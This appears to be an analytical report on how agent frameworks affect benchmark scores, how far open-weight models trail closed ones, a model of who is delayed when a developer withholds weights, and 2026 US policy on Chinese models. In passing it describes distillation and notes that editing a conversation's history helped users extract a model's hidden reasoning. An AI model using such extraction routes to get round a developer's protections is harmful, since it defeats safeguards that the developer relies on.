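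Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the framework isn't simply bad. Judging by the logs, it seems to have led GPT-5.4 into a poor way of working. GPT-5.4 looked at images of charts in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Looking at charts was reliable when the paper's code had run properly, but when an agent resorted to it after abandoning the code, the answer was right only about half the time.

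Liu and Han traced the 9.2-point gap in their table to a small fault in how OpenCode handles overlong responses. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes exceeds the length limit for one response. Claude Code then prompts it to continue, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit seemed to help. Yet OpenCode was the best framework for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, so a ranking of frameworks based on one model may be wrong for another.

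A framework can also make up for a limitation. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. A framework that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than 21,000 runs. Frameworks written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching frameworks changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI concluded that frameworks matter most for weaker models, and older models seem to have depended more on the right framework.

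Those figures are the largest gaps, not typical ones, and other settings can easily inflate them. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own test in February 2026, but according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade changed the framework, the test environments and the token limits all at once. The token limits alone could matter a lot, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that cybersecurity tests with modest limits on computing power understate what models can do.

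### Gains that the next model absorbs

A framework's advantage can disappear when developers train the same skill into the next model. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to think "step by step" improved its results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training compute. Many models now write out their reasoning without being asked, so the instruction helps much less.

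The choice of framework seems to matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software tasks and found that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the framework. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though that range covers two models. The scores come from different teams, so the comparison is rough.

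Liu and Han tested the framework's effect more directly by running Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. The number of the 45 hardest tasks it solved changed by at most one. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line made no larger difference. They also cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of another framework and found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled.

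An old framework might even hold back a newer model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025 by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. The team suggested that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models now hindered stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to Claude Code.

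Neither explanation fits the later results very well. After the researchers corrected and replaced some tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's view that agent frameworks remain a key factor in advancing frontier AI. That may still hold for tasks less familiar than programming. But where the next model achieves the same gain without the framework, the framework gave its users a head start of one model generation and did not permanently speed up progress.

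### Open tools as training material

Public tools could have a more lasting effect if developers use them to train models. An agent benchmark contains tasks, a safe place to attempt them and an automatic check. A developer needs the same things to let a model practise. Dan and colleagues note that two training environments for coding agents, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, use the same format as the public SWE-bench tests. Developers can also save records of agents' work and fine-tune a model on them.

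Fine-tuning on records from an agent framework clearly changes what a model can do, though some of what the model learns is specific to that framework. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one framework lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Models without that fine-tuning varied far less between frameworks.

The leaderboard team warned that companies can tune models to their own frameworks, which could put independent projects like C's at a disadvantage. So far the advantage looks small. On the hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the two open frameworks. On the other tasks, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own framework than in the outside ones.

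It is still unknown how much open environments and records have contributed to the strongest models. Comparisons of finished agents can't measure this, because they hold the model fixed and any benefit from training is already part of it.

### What publishing a framework changes

Without any framework, a model can't fix a program or answer a clinic's email, so the first working framework adds a great deal. But the essential part is small. Mini-SWE-agent, which its makers describe as a 100-line agent, came within 0.2 points of Claude Code on average across the four models in the table. If C had kept its framework private, a competent programmer could have written a basic replacement.

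Open frameworks therefore mostly give more people access to existing capability. Someone with a good model and free software can nearly match a large company's product that uses the same model, at least in programming, but they can't get much beyond the model's limits. Qwen3.6 in its best framework solved 71.5% of the tasks, while Opus 5.5 in its worst solved 93.1%.

There is much less evidence that open frameworks directly advance the frontier. They can do so when the strongest model has been running in a framework that suits it badly, as GPT-5.4 was in CORE-Agent, but this only recovers ability the model already had. Their indirect effect through training might matter more.

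Given these results, safety features are a good basis for E's choice of framework, since switching to one with stricter permissions would probably reduce capability only slightly. E should still test the new framework with B's model before switching, because nearly all of the evidence comes from programming and a bad match could reduce capability far more than the average.

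## How far open models trail closed ones, and what withholding a release delays

An agent framework adds little to a good model, so what people can do with free software depends mostly on the best model they can download. That model usually trails the best closed one by several months. This capability lag affects how much time defenders have to prepare for a dangerous new ability, and how much one developer can achieve by keeping its weights private.

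### How to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model's score and count the days since a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026 using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

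When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. Neither model changed in the next 29 days, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Studies that measure the lag on release days therefore tend to find shorter lags than studies that average it over every day. If each new leading open model arrived 64 days behind and its successor came 90 days later, the average lag would be 64 + 90/2 = 109 days.

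Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to average the lag between open and closed models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the index's method. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that were never run on the same tests.

The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI needs a rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an estimated score of 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two may be equally good. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the average lag for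 January to May 2026 was four months. It was six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's main estimate to be higher.

The average gap over the same period was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The same index can therefore support an estimate of four, six or seven months. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, but that figure covered nearly three years of releases, so comparing it with these estimates gives only weak evidence that the lag has grown since.

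### Estimates and their biases

Lags also differ between skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far there as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

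Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones from the length of the tasks that agents can finish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for a test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, from January 2023 | 3 months |
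| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, on one day | 93 days |

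Most of these figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. One reason is that developers can tune a model to public tests, by training on similar questions or adjusting it until its score rises. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch AI suspects that their developers do this tuning more aggressively. In a comparison of 17 tests, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

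That difference may overstate the real gap. Some of the private tests had partly leaked. Testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a model looks worse than it is if the host runs it badly.

Companies that develop closed models also have unreleased models that nobody outside can test. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Open models' lag behind such models would be longer than their lag behind released ones, but outsiders can't calculate it.

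The studies also disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025. In the comparison of 17 tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Raschka's index puts R1 130 days behind at release, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Even when the lag is short, open models can also be much less capable than closed ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An attacker may care more about price than ability, though. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far.

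### What a steady lag can't reveal

Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and open models follow four months behind. Published models and papers may give every developer new ideas, including the closed companies, and the frontier would rise by only 11 points a year without them. Or the closed companies may do all the original work while open developers copy it, in which case the frontier would still rise by 14 points a year without open releases. In both cases, a graph of the scores would show two parallel lines four months apart.

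Suppose the best closed model scores v × t at time t, and the best open one scores v × (t − L). The lag is L whatever the pace v, so measuring the lag can't show whether openness raises v. A shrinking lag can't show this either, because open developers may be contributing more or may have become better at copying. To find how openness affects the frontier, researchers have to vary how much people share and measure the pace of progress, as the programming contests with hidden entries did on a small scale.

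The dispute over distillation is largely about how much open developers copy. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A developer sends the other model many questions, saves its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text.

In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic's response to such attempts in October included stopping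 users from editing a conversation's history, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Such edits had helped users extract the model's reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the catching up is due to distillation. In November, Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

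Followers have another advantage, because training a model to a level others have already reached takes less computing power over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, or about 2.5 to 4 over four months. A developer with a fraction of the leader's chips could therefore follow closely without copying anyone's outputs. But the estimate can't separate better training methods from copying either, since a model that learned from a stronger model's answers would also appear to need less computing power.

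On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. This makes it more plausible that openness affects the frontier, because ideas spread between organisations much more easily than chips. But it doesn't show that open research supplied the ideas, since closed companies keep many of their methods secret. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which favours the richest companies.

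Anthropic's October measures may provide better evidence. If they work and other companies adopt similar ones, developers who depend on distillation should start to fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after the measures, too soon to show whether they are having this effect.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use it to break into systems, and defenders could use it to fix the flaws first. Keeping the weights private delays only the people who can't get an equivalent model another way. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or distil the model, while a volunteer who maintains a small software library would probably have to wait.

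Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this idea into a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. The developer can choose among four policies:

- It can keep control by selling access or approving each user.
- It can give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later.
- It can publish the weights at once with safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
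- It can publish the weights with almost no safeguards.

If the developer keeps control, each group waits a random length of time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's release, λ is the sum of their rates.

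Immediate release ends the wait. Compared with keeping control, it therefore raises a group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table applies this to sophisticated attackers and defenders one year after release. The first row uses Commey's illustrative waiting times and assumes that the model is equally useful to both.

| Case | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Gain for attackers | Gain for defenders |
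|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers somewhat faster | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders much faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers much faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, release helps defenders more, because many of the attackers would have found a substitute within the year. In the second, it helps attackers almost four times as much. The third shows that whether release helps defenders or attackers more doesn't depend on speed alone.

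Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full benefit. Commey therefore compares

d × (defenders' gain)

with

s × (sophisticated attackers' gain) + o × (opportunistic attackers' gain) + I

where d is the protection that each unit of capability brings, s and o are the harm it brings in each group's hands, and I is the expected cost of being unable to recall the weights. Safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they may stop many of the opportunists.

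Giving the model to selected defenders first helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A four-month head start then succeeds about half the time, and a one-year head start about 70% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

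Finding a flaw quickly protects users only if they also receive the repair in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Commey also compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, continued control in 18% and release with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Continued control was best in 32% of combinations with a wider range and 8% with a narrower one. None of the main inputs comes from data, so the model is useful for identifying what a developer needs to know, but not for choosing a policy.

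The assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is especially doubtful, because one of the most likely substitutes is another company's open-weight model, which attackers and defenders get on the same day. The side that can put it to use faster then has the advantage.

The capability lag can't simply replace λ in these equations either, because it measures when someone published a comparable model, not when a particular group could use one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A government could probably do that within days, but clinic F could never do it without a hosting company.

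### "Others would have released it anyway"

Suppose A publishes a model that lets attackers carry out ten extra break-ins a month, and someone else would have published an equivalent four months later. A's decision to publish leads to about 40 extra break-ins. A can fairly say that the extra break-ins from the fifth month on would have happened anyway, which reduces what A has to answer for but doesn't excuse the first four months.

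The argument is strongest when an equivalent model is already public. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. Withholding Ergo would have kept little general capability from anyone who could run the Kimi model. But a general score doesn't show whether two models are equivalent in a specific dangerous skill, in running cost, or in how easily someone can remove their safeguards.

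The argument that releasing a model makes no difference is much weaker when it rests on a prediction about rivals. Suppose three companies have equivalent models, and each publishes its own because it expects the other two to do so. Each can truthfully say that its decision changed nothing. Yet if all three had withheld their models, attackers would have had to wait for a fourth company to catch up.

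Thompson rejected this excuse for public officials because it would clear everyone involved. By Thompson's test, all three companies are responsible, because each company's release would have been necessary for the harm if the other two had held back. Each company that publishes also makes the prediction more likely to come true, because it gives its rivals a better reason to publish.

A developer who relies on this argument should therefore be able to say who would release an equivalent, when, and what evidence supports that prediction. If the rivals reason the same way, the developer has a good reason to propose that they all wait, or to support a rule that binds them all.

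The developer's own interests deserve scrutiny whether it releases a model or withholds it. Commey points out that keeping a model closed protects a company's subscription income, so the company may withhold more than safety requires. A company that profits from wide adoption may publish too readily, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

The argument also covers only whether A should publish its model, not how. If A had kept its model private, B could have fine-tuned a similar open model for medical billing, and the leak at clinic F might well have happened anyway. But the existence of other open models is no reason for A to withhold its safety test results.

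### The American debate of 2026

The releases of GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July led American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included limits on government purchases, security warnings, and pressure from regulators. The Commerce Department had also looked at adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

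PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that restrictions on the most advanced closed American models were making companies more interested in open ones. A government that limits access to closed models can thus increase the use of models it has less control over.

Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked policymakers on 24 July not to restrict open weights prematurely (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They admitted that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They also asked lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to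 address unlawful copying through narrower rules. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models because it increases demand for chips and cloud services.

Their point about defenders is still a good one. A ban on Chinese weights would have taken away the model that Hugging Face used to defend itself, while attackers abroad could have ignored the ban. In Commey's terms, it would have delayed defenders without slowing sophisticated attackers much.

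The White House chose a lighter approach. Under a testing framework it showed to companies on 4 August, developers of the closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would voluntarily submit those models to the government before release. The framework left out American open-weight models, although officials might include them later if their abilities increased sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

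This makes more sense if open models keep trailing closed ones by several months, because tests of the best closed models then give early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. Without that lag it seems backwards, since a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. Even with the lag, tests of closed models can't show whether a particular open model has weak safeguards, and they would give no warning if an open model overtook the best closed ones.

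In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". By then Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The remaining restrictions were mostly limits on government purchases and companies' own technical defences.

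Later proposals try to influence open release without banning it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues for a safe harbour that would give American developers of open-weight models some legal protection. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right points in the supply chain. Chip controls, for example, can slow the training of the next model but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

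A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.
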